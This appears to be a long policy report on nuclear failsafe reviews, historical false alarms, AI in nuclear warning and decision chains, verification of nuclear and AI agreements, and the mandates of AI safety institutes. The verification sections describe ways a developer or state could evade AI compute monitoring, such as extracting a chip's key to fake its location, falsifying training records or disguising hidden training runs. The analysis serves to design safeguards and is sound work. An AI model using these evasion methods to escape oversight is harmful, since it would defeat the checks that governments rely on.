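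Each step on this path can fail in two ways. For example, a satellite can mistake something harmless for a launch, or it can miss a real one. Making the satellite less sensitive would reduce false alarms but increase the chance of missing an attack. Reviewers therefore have to check how every proposed fix affects both risks.

To rank the failures, reviewers need to know how often each one happens and how likely the remaining safeguards are to miss it. Suppose a radar gives a false reading once a year, and later checks miss one such reading in 100,000. Suppose also that the computer that distributes warnings develops a fault once a century, and later checks miss it one time in 100. On average, the radar fault would lead to a mistaken launch once in 100,000 years and the computer fault once in 10,000 years. The computer is the more urgent problem, although the radar causes nearly all the incidents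 that staff see.

Real reviewers would have much rougher figures, and sometimes none. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of how often its computers and communications equipment sent out false information. Its spokesmen thought it might happen two or three times a year.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon's command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. Launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

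NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation reached the live warning displays because the separation between testing and live operations failed. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

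Officers caught the error by contacting the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough that some officers doubted the warning from the start. Even so, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on its screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to documents the National Security Archive later published. NORAD afterwards set up a separate facility for testing new software, so it no longer had to use the live system.

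The next serious alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD could not see the mistake, because it had no display of what it was sending.

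Officers noticed that the sensors showed nothing, that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and that different command posts were receiving warnings of different attacks. NORAD then changed the routine messages to report only the condition of the line, and added a display of outgoing messages and a program to compare them with the original data. SAC told its duty officers that, in most circumstances, they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting crews.

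According to a Pentagon account released by the National Security Archive, engineers changed a computer program after the 3 June alarm so that it would recognise the same error. But when NORAD recreated the conditions on 6 June to find the fault, the false warnings returned and the new program did not immediately identify them. SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers should have tested the fix on equipment that could not send warnings to bomber bases.

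One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recounted that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning. The aide reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits a 3 a.m. call much better, since the 1979 alarm began in daytime.

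Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the faulty data. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the same alarms could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also thinks that defence officials preferred to blame cheap chips and wrong tapes because this spared them from examining how they had designed and run the system.

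On 26 September 1983, at a tense time, a Soviet satellite system reported that several American Minuteman missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, correctly judged the report false (UPI, 2019). The sensors had failed, probably by mistaking sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines. Petrov later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars also found no missiles.

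There is little reliable evidence of what the Soviet Union changed afterwards. According to some accounts, it began checking such readings against a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov's judgement was good, but it depended partly on a guess about American war plans, and another officer might have guessed differently.

### Locks on warheads

Electronic locks on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, are an older example of a modest safety measure. They keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code, so a thief or rogue officer who has the weapon cannot use it without the code.

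In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a single American sentry. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. Many officers disliked the locks because they feared that a code might not arrive in wartime or that a lock might jam. Some also took the locks as a sign that civilians did not trust them.

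A lock also works only if people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command had for years set the launch codes on its missiles to eight zeros so that a missing code could not delay a launch. The US Air Force has denied this.

The US Navy resisted coded controls the longest, because a submarine may be out of contact when war begins, and a crew without the code could not retaliate. The Navy accepted the controls only after a failsafe review studied them, and finished installing them on its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997, more than thirty years after Kennedy's order. British submarine crews can reportedly still fire without a code from ashore.

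### Who has carried out a review

That failsafe review began in 1990. Former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired it, and five study groups covered subjects such as weapon systems and command and control. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the reviewers tried to stay independent by taking briefings from experts outside government, using red teams to challenge their findings and considering dissenting views.

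The review recommended more than 50 steps, according to the Arms Control Association, but most remain classified. The submarine locks are the only major change that outsiders can confirm. The reviewers also studied devices that would let commanders destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. However, an enemy who learned the destruct signal could use it against missiles that the United States had meant to fire. Little is public about what happened to the idea.

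Congress ordered the second review in the 2022 defence authorisation act, in response to new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The review, which the Biden administration announced in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, covered the weapons, the command and control system, and the sensors and computers that warn of an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* recommended a broad mandate that included procedures and policy as well as equipment.

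The reviewers finished in 2024 but have published no findings. NTI reports that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, assumed that it had not yet received one, but NTI is probably better informed. Berghofer also found no public statement from the Trump administration on whether it would carry out the recommendations. Congress could ask the Pentagon for an annual count of how many recommendations it has completed, delayed or rejected. The public could then see whether anyone was following up, and the count would reveal no weaknesses to an enemy.

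No other nuclear-armed state is known to have done a comparable review. France comes closest in openness. Its defence code describes a system of government control in which one chain of people handles security and another carries out nuclear orders. The French government last made a substantial update in 2024 and reports to parliament on the system. Britain has a secretive group that appears to audit weaknesses across its nuclear forces, but no single public document sets out its safeguards.

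NTI and its partners have held workshops with experts and officials from Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan. In February 2026, 75 senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. The term "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian, and French officials tend to avoid it, but a government could carry out the same work under any name.

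### Whether reviews address the main danger

One objection is that states already check their own forces. In March 2023 Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked in the House of Lords whether Britain would follow the American example. The British defence minister Baroness Goldie replied that the existing arrangements were very robust, with regulation both inside and outside the ministry, and would not discuss details (Hansard, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

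Routine checks surely catch many faults, but the people who do them tend to share the assumptions of those who designed the system. NORAD had trained staff and backup computers in 1980, yet its staff could not see the messages it was sending. In 2007, despite decades of rules for handling warheads, the US Air Force flew cruise missiles from one base to another without realising they were nuclear-armed. Outsiders with security clearance are more likely to ask why a procedure exists. They can miss problems too, and secrecy makes it hard to tell how much the American reviews added.

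A more serious objection is that accidents make up only a small share of nuclear risk. When Williams and colleagues asked respondents how an accidental nuclear detonation would change their forecasts, the median forecast of catastrophe did not move. Respondents worried much more about fighting between nuclear powers. If failsafe reviews prevented only technical accidents, it would be hard to explain why the median expert expected them to cut risk by 20%.

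A review can also improve the decisions leaders make in a deliberate crisis. It can test whether a president would hear about doubts over a warning, whether advisers could join the call in time and whether the launch procedure gives the president a real option to wait. Senators Hart and Goldwater raised a related problem in 1980. Officers had coped well with false data, but the confusion afterwards made the senators wonder whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with false data.

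Suppose accidents and unauthorised launches account for 10% of the risk of catastrophe, mistakes during crises for 40%, and informed decisions to attack for 50%. A review that halved the risk from accidents and unauthorised launches would cut the total by 5%. If it also prevented a third of the mistakes during crises, it would cut the total by about 18%. These shares are invented, but they illustrate why a failsafe review could plausibly achieve what the experts expected only if it examined how leaders make decisions as well as the hardware.

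### Where AI could enter the chain

AI could help detect missile launches in satellite data, combine data from many sensors, summarise the situation for leaders and compare possible responses. Good models might reduce false alarms, and faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) names attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making as areas of concern.

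Combining sensor data carries an easily overlooked danger. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. A satellite system and a radar system would each detect any real attack, but each also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If a commander has only one of these systems and it reports an attack, there is about a 1% chance that the attack is real. If both systems report an attack and their false alarms are independent, the chance is about 99%.

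Now suppose that a model merges the data from both sensors into a single answer for the commander, and that the model itself wrongly reports an attack on one day in 10,000. The chance that a reported attack is real falls back to about 1%, even if the screen shows that both sensors agree. The commander would no longer have the independent check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

A human who only approves the model's conclusion adds little protection here. The officer sees only what the model presents, has a few minutes at most, and may know that the model has been right thousands of times. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's answer. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence units shot down a British and an American aircraft under human supervision, killing three airmen, after the units' computers misidentified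 the planes as missiles.

The Soviet Perimeter system, from the 1980s, shows how narrow a human role can become. If Moscow's leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. Those officers would have had almost no information beyond the conditions the system had already checked.

Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control would not remove all the risk. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, told 80,000 Hours that AI in ordinary weapons could speed up a war so much that a crisis that would have lasted two weeks takes two hours. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov is said to have helped prevent the launch of a nuclear torpedo. A faster crisis might leave no time for someone like him to object.

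### What a risk assessment would ask

An AI risk assessment would apply the method of a failsafe review to one model and the people who use it. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that agreed assessments, together with a ban on high-risk uses, would cut nuclear risk by a fifth. The table gives examples of questions assessors could ask.

| Use of AI | Possible failure | Question for assessors |
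|---|---|---|
| Attack warning | The model mistakes an unfamiliar natural event for a launch | How does it perform on past false alarms that it did not see in training? |
| Data fusion | One fault makes several sensors appear to agree | Can officers see each sensor's data by a route that bypasses the model? |
| Decision advice | The model leaves out evidence against an attack, or the option to wait | Does every summary include both? |
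| Any of these | An attacker or a faulty update changes the model's behaviour | Who can alter the model, and can staff work without it? |

Testing is unusually hard because no warning system has ever recorded a real nuclear attack. Developers would have to train a model partly on simulations, and it might learn features of the simulations that a real attack would lack. Such a model might also have classified the 1979 alarm as a real attack, since that alarm came from a simulation.

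Assessors should test the officers as well. They could plant 20 false recommendations among genuine ones during exercises and count how many the officers reject. If officers rejected only three, human approval would catch about 15% of the model's errors, so a government should not treat it as an important safeguard. The government could then give officers more time, show them the raw data or have them write down their own judgement before they see the model's.

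### What leaders have said about human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Goldie told the Lords in 2023 that Britain would keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's written statement and the Chinese government's account both included this point. Agreement between the two was new and valuable, but the statement covered only the final decision and included no way to verify compliance. A government could honour it and still let an AI model produce the warning, the analysis and the recommended response.

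The American and Chinese accounts of the November 2026 talks between President Trump and Xi in Shenzhen differed more. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, AsiaOne reported. No written statement released after the talks included that point, and the Chinese account referred more broadly to keeping AI under human control.

A promise to involve humans in all military decisions would cover more than the 2024 statement did, but it is weaker than a promise of human control, because an officer who presses a button to approve a model's recommendation can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

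A written agreement could be narrower and more useful. For example, both governments could promise never to raise the alert level of their nuclear forces on a model's output alone, and to require an officer to check the data from at least two independent sensors first. Neither could easily verify that the other was keeping the promise, but each could build the rule into its own procedures and test it in its next review.

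## Verifying nuclear limits and AI agreements

It is hard to verify a promise that officers will always check the sensor data before raising an alert, because no foreign government can watch them do it. A limit on missiles is easier to verify because missiles are large and inspectors can count them. AI agreements fall in between, because the data centres that train frontier models are enormous, but the models are files and so are easy to hide.

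### Declare, notify, inspect, settle

Verification usually has four steps. Each party declares what it has and where, then notifies the other of any changes. Inspectors visit some of the declared places to check the declarations. A standing committee tries to settle any disagreements about the findings. The parties also use satellites and other intelligence throughout.

New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, used this procedure in full. From 2018 it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the two sides counted the actual warheads on missiles but counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. They did this because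 both countries normally keep bombs in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the aircraft. A country could therefore own far more than 1,550 warheads without breaking the treaty.

Twice a year, each side declared its total of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Between declarations, they sent each other notifications. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it.

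Under New START, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes a visit to a missile or submarine base. The hosts declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads themselves. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. In 2011 both countries used all 18 inspections, according to the US government's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

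Disputes went to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise.

### How New START ended

New START inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. By the time travel was practical again, Russia had invaded Ukraine. Lewis and Stein (2022), in *New New START or New Finish?*, discussed how hard it would be to hold inspections during that war. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and a week later it stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data and, from June, its notifications. The US State Department (2023) offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied with the treaty again, but Russia did not.

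Russia said it would still respect the limits. In its report on 2024, the State Department, working without inspections, had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over them. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. Satellite images show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone.

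The inspections had therefore been settling a fairly narrow question. A few extra warheads would hardly have changed the military balance. The State Department did not consider Russia's non-compliance a threat to American security, and it conceded that inspections would have left some uncertainty. But military planners who can't rule out a small breach tend to plan for a larger one, and a legislature is unlikely to approve a new treaty with a country it suspects of breaking the old one.

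In September 2025 Russia proposed that it and the United States keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. The Arms Control Association says the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

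Those six months passed without a new agreement. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and cited a source who said the two governments were not discussing the subject. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

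On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

Nothing binding has replaced New START. The United States and Russia can still monitor each other by satellite, and their separate 1988 agreement on missile launch notices did not expire with the treaty. China has little reason to join a new treaty soon. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

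Washington and Moscow could restart part of the old system without waiting for China by exchanging the same figures every six months as before, even with no limit to compare them against. Nobody could confirm the figures without inspections, but a false declaration would be risky for a government that did not know what the other side's intelligence agencies had seen.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

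The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never taken effect, yet most of its verification system is running. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and still lacks nine: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew in 2023. A preparatory body in Vienna, the CTBTO, has been building the monitoring network. It has a budget of about $130 million a year and nearly 300 staff (CTBTO, 2026).

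The full network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 90% of these facilities already operate. Seismic stations detect shock waves in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up sound too low for people to hear. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. Within hours of a suspicious event, member states receive an estimate of its location, time, depth and size.

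The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. In a February statement, the CTBTO (2026) said it could detect nuclear test explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. A state could conceivably learn something useful from a smaller test.

The United States recently accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. An American official gave its magnitude as 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO (2026) said both were far below the size at which it could identify a nuclear test, so its data could not settle the accusation.

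An on-site inspection might settle such a case, but states can request one only once the treaty is in force, and the treaty organisation's executive council would have to approve it. The CTBTO holds practice inspections in the meantime. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes an exercise in October and November for which organisers shipped about 150 tonnes of equipment. Some of the roughly 250 experts played inspectors, while others played the state under suspicion. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, confirmed in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026) that Russian experts were taking part, although Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

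Governments can therefore build much of a verification system before they agree on the rules it will be used to check. Much of the nuclear monitoring already works without ratification, which may also help explain why nuclear experts expected ratification to cut the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth. But the network had advantages that few other systems would have. Its stations mostly monitor from a distance, so a state under suspicion doesn't have to let anyone in, and the same data help with tsunami warnings and earthquake research.

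### What a random inspection can catch

Inspectors can rarely visit everything. Suppose a country declares 100 sites and inspectors visit 18 of them each year, chosen at random. If one site is breaking the rules, they have an 18% chance of visiting it. If five sites are, the chance that the inspectors miss all five is

(82/100) × (81/99) × (80/98) × (79/97) × (78/96) ≈ 0.36

so they catch at least one about 64% of the time. Time also helps. A single violation that stays in place for five years, with a new random selection each year, has a 63% chance of discovery.

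Suppose each undetected violation is worth one unit to the cheating state. With one violation, the state has an 82% chance of keeping that unit and an 18% chance of exposure, so a penalty of more than about 4.6 units (0.82 ÷ 0.18) is enough to deter it. With five violations, the state could gain five units but has only a 36% chance of keeping them, so a penalty of about 2.8 units is enough. Sampling therefore deters large-scale cheating better than small-scale cheating, which suits nuclear limits because a few hidden warheads matter much less than a few hundred.

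New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that these had to cover only 35 Russian sites. Inspectors could have reached about half the sites in a year by going to a different one each time. But they counted the warheads on only one missile per visit. If five of the 50 missiles at a base carried an extra warhead, a visit there would have had only a one in ten chance of catching the violation. Inspectors could improve their odds by using intelligence to choose where to go.

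All of these calculations assume that the violation is at a declared site. If a country hides missiles in an undeclared warehouse, random inspections of declared sites will not find them, even if inspectors visit all 100. Finding the warehouse takes satellites, spies, defectors or records of what left the factory. Declarations make that search easier, because once every legal missile has a number and a registered location, a photograph of a missile somewhere else is evidence of a breach, and the other side doesn't need to prove the total number of missiles.

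### What inspectors could check in AI

The same distinction between declared and undeclared activity applies to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on work that uses thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. A verifier would have to confirm that a developer had described its declared work accurately and that the tests of its models were genuine. The verifier would also have to confirm that known data centres were doing no undeclared work and that there were no hidden data centres.

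The table sets out what an agreement could cover.

| What to check | How | Usable now | Still research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Registry of sales and serial numbers; visits to count them | Yes, where owners cooperate | Finding chips that never entered the registry |
| Location of chips | Visits; timing a chip's replies to known servers | Useful against ordinary smuggling | Checks that a state with a good laboratory could not fake |
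| Power and use of a data centre | Satellite images, electricity meters, sensors on the hardware | Rough size and total power | Reliably telling training from other work |
| Size of a training run | Repeating parts of the computation from stored records | Small trials | Secret frontier models on thousands of chips |
| Test results | Inspectors run or watch the tests | Yes, with the developer's help | Proof that the tested model is the one in use, without revealing it |

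A location check relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and then move the chip anywhere.

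A verifier can look for hidden AI training by comparing the chip time available at a data centre with the work its owner declares. A site with 50,000 chips, for example, has 36 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner declares work that needs 30 million, the remaining 6 million might be repairs and idle time. But if each chip usefully performs 400 trillion operations per second, those hours are also enough for a hidden training run of nearly 10²⁵ operations, about the size at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. To tell the two apart, the verifier needs a good estimate of how efficiently the declared work should have run. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

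A verifier can check a training run with the same sampling method used in missile inspections. The developer saves the model's state at regular intervals and records the data used in between. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the computation on a trusted machine and compares the results. If a developer falsified 100 of 10,000 intervals, a verifier who repeated 300 at random would detect the fraud about 95% of the time, using roughly 3% of the original run's computation. A developer who needed to falsify only one interval would escape detection 97% of the time.

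### What works today

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate equipment, one with taps on the cables between chips and the other with sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviewed staff, and intelligence agencies.

The verification layers that rely on people need no new technology, so governments could use them soonest. Training a frontier model takes many employees, and keeping a violation secret could require many of them to stay quiet. It is unclear how reliably someone would report one. If 50 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%. In a country where reporting means prison, each person's chance might be closer to zero, and the developer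 could also assign its most loyal staff to the project.

Technical methods are less mature. Some chip security features are already common because customers want them for ordinary cybersecurity. But Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices.

Two papers from 2026 are consistent with that judgement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a schematic design for a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips so that it can be checked later. *OVIG* develops a way to check training by repeating selected steps. Different machines produce slightly different numbers even when they run the same computation honestly, so the method has to allow a margin of error, and too large a margin would leave room for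 cheating. According to the paper, cryptographic proofs could offer stronger guarantees, but they still require a lot of computation and are hard to use for routine training of large models.

In the most direct test of sensors, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the researcher recorded the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings included training hidden inside declared ordinary use, the kind of cheating a sensor would have to catch. Such experiments are valuable, but an inspector at a frontier data centre would face many thousands of chips and an owner who might be trying to disguise the signal.

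On present evidence, governments could verify an agreement to declare large data centres and admit visitors to them, but they could not yet confidently verify a limit on the size of training runs, at least against a state determined to cheat.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear treaties, which supporters of AI verification often use as a model, are a weaker comparison than they look, mainly because software is so easy to copy. Moving a warhead leaves one fewer at the original base, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors see no change. Disarmament is also harder to prove for AI, because a developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive at home. By contrast, the United States removed six Minuteman missiles from its New START count in 2024, five of them by launching them or firing their engines on the ground.

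Verification of AI agreements has to concentrate on training and on running a model for millions of users, because both take a lot of hardware. It offers little protection once a dangerous model has leaked or its developer has published it, because a small group can then run the model on too few chips for anyone to notice.

Hardware is also a poor measure of AI capability. Two developers with the same number of chips may produce models of very different ability, depending on their data and methods, whereas a state with twice as many warheads of the same type can destroy roughly twice as many targets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the computing power for a model's initial training, but describes them as a proxy, chosen because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify a better rule. Baker and colleagues point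 out that even perfect verification of a technical rule would not show that the rule reduces the danger.

A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training gets more efficient. Suppose a limit keeps developers from producing a dangerous ability that takes 32,000 chips. If the computing power needed halves every year, 1,000 chips will be enough after five years, which is at the lower edge of what Baker and colleagues' methods could oversee. New START kept the same warhead limit until it expired, but an AI agreement would need a limit that its members could lower regularly, perhaps every year. Each cut would bring more universities and small companies under inspection. At some point the intrusion would probably become unacceptable, so a limit on computing power is best seen as a way to gain time.

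One advantage of AI for inspectors is that they could, in principle, install equipment in a data centre that takes measurements all year round. Nuclear inspectors mostly have to leave the weapons untouched, and a country could exploit the gaps between their visits to a missile base.

### Secrecy and intrusion

The most common objection is that verification would expose secrets. A frontier model can represent billions of dollars of research, and someone could steal it by copying a file. Data centres may also handle military work. Neither the United States nor China would let the other's engineers look through its computers.

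The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is that inspectors don't need to see the secrets themselves. New START inspectors counted warheads that were hidden under covers. The equivalent for AI would be a small computing cluster that both sides have examined and physically secured. It would check the developer's records against the declaration and release only the result. This seems right in principle, but such a cluster is much harder to build than a warhead cover, because each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a way to extract data. Baker and colleagues list building these clusters as work still to do.

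Countries may also distrust the chips themselves. If an American company designs a chip that reports on its own use, the operators of a Chinese data centre have good reason to wonder whether it also sends other information. The United States would have similar doubts about Chinese chips. Separate devices that both governments have inspected avoid part of this problem, which is a reason to develop them even though built-in features could eventually give more precise results.

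Verification can also give too much power to whoever runs it. A system that can detect when a chip is being used to break a rule may also be able to switch it off, and a government could use that ability against a rival's economy or its own citizens. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action and limiting checks to very large amounts of computing power, which would exempt ordinary users and most researchers. They are also wary of relying on improved lie detectors in staff interviews, since governments could abuse those too.

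Some people doubt that international verification is needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls on chips and very good protection against model theft. Other countries would then have to trust American developers, and the approach would stop working if the lead disappeared. Verification might also make export controls more selective. Baker and colleagues argue that if a seller could confirm how a customer used its chips, the United States might be able to permit some sales that it now forbids to whole countries.

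There is currently no international limit on AI training to verify. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but he announced no verifiable rule. Governments can begin testing verification equipment without one. The United States and China could each choose one civilian data centre, install the same power sensors and have their own team try to hide training runs from the sensors. The two countries could then compare how often the sensors detected the runs, without giving each other access to their models.

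## Giving an AI safety institute its mandate

Governments can already test frontier AI models when developers cooperate, and several have set up institutes to do it. An institute's mandate determines which models its staff may examine, at what stage, and what happens if they find something alarming.

### From access to a finding

Testers with an ordinary account see only what a customer sees. A developer can also give them a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so they can test what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its restrictions. Some tests require records of the model's reasoning or details of its training.

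The testers next settle on a question. *Is this model dangerous?* is too vague to test. *Could it help an untrained person break into a hospital's network?* tells them to build a simulated network, a set of tasks and a scoring rule. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of discussions among ten members of an international network, lists setting the objective first among the points they agree on. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

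Testers then try to get the best performance from the model, a step called elicitation. A model that fails on a plain request may succeed with better tools, more time or a different prompt. Real attackers would try all of these, so weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. To learn how a product treats ordinary users, testers should use ordinary settings instead.

They also read transcripts of the model's attempts, because a model can fail when a tool breaks or succeed by finding the answer online. The result also needs a margin of error. If a model completes 7 of 10 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

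Finally, the testers report to the developer, who may fix the problem and ask for another test. Sometimes they also report to an official with the power to act. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute advises testers who are short of time to ask at the start who will use the result and which results would change the next step. Legislators could ask the same questions before they write a mandate.

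### Statute or executive order

A president can issue or revoke an executive order quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. The AI safety institute set up under Biden survived, but it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

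Trump issued his own order on 2 June 2026. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), it created a voluntary framework for federal agencies to assess the national security risks of frontier models and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check what developers had been asked to do.

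A statute can create penalties, authorise funding for several years and outlast a president. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June to put the American centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But legislation is slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

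A law is also harder to amend, and laws about AI go out of date quickly. The best compromise is probably for a statute to establish the institute and guarantee its independence and right of access, while leaving its staff to choose the tests and update the thresholds.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access has advantages. A developer that trusts the testers may show them more than a law would require, and its engineers can help them set up the model properly. But a company compelled by law may send everything through its lawyers.

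The main weakness of voluntary testing is that the most careless developer is also the most likely to refuse. A company that agrees can still hand over its model a few days before launch, when there is no time to fix anything. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition wanted mandatory, independent audits.

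A law could set a minimum, such as four weeks' access to a model without its safeguards, and the institute could negotiate for more. Developers would have a reason to agree if the institute's testers found flaws that the developers' own staff had missed.

"Voluntary" can also be misleading when a government has other ways to pressure a company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, American developers already face something close to a licensing system, but without published rules or a clear way to appeal.

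### Before internal use or before release

Release is a convenient time to test a model because the model is nearly finished, the developer has to prepare documents anyway, and there are only a few releases a year.

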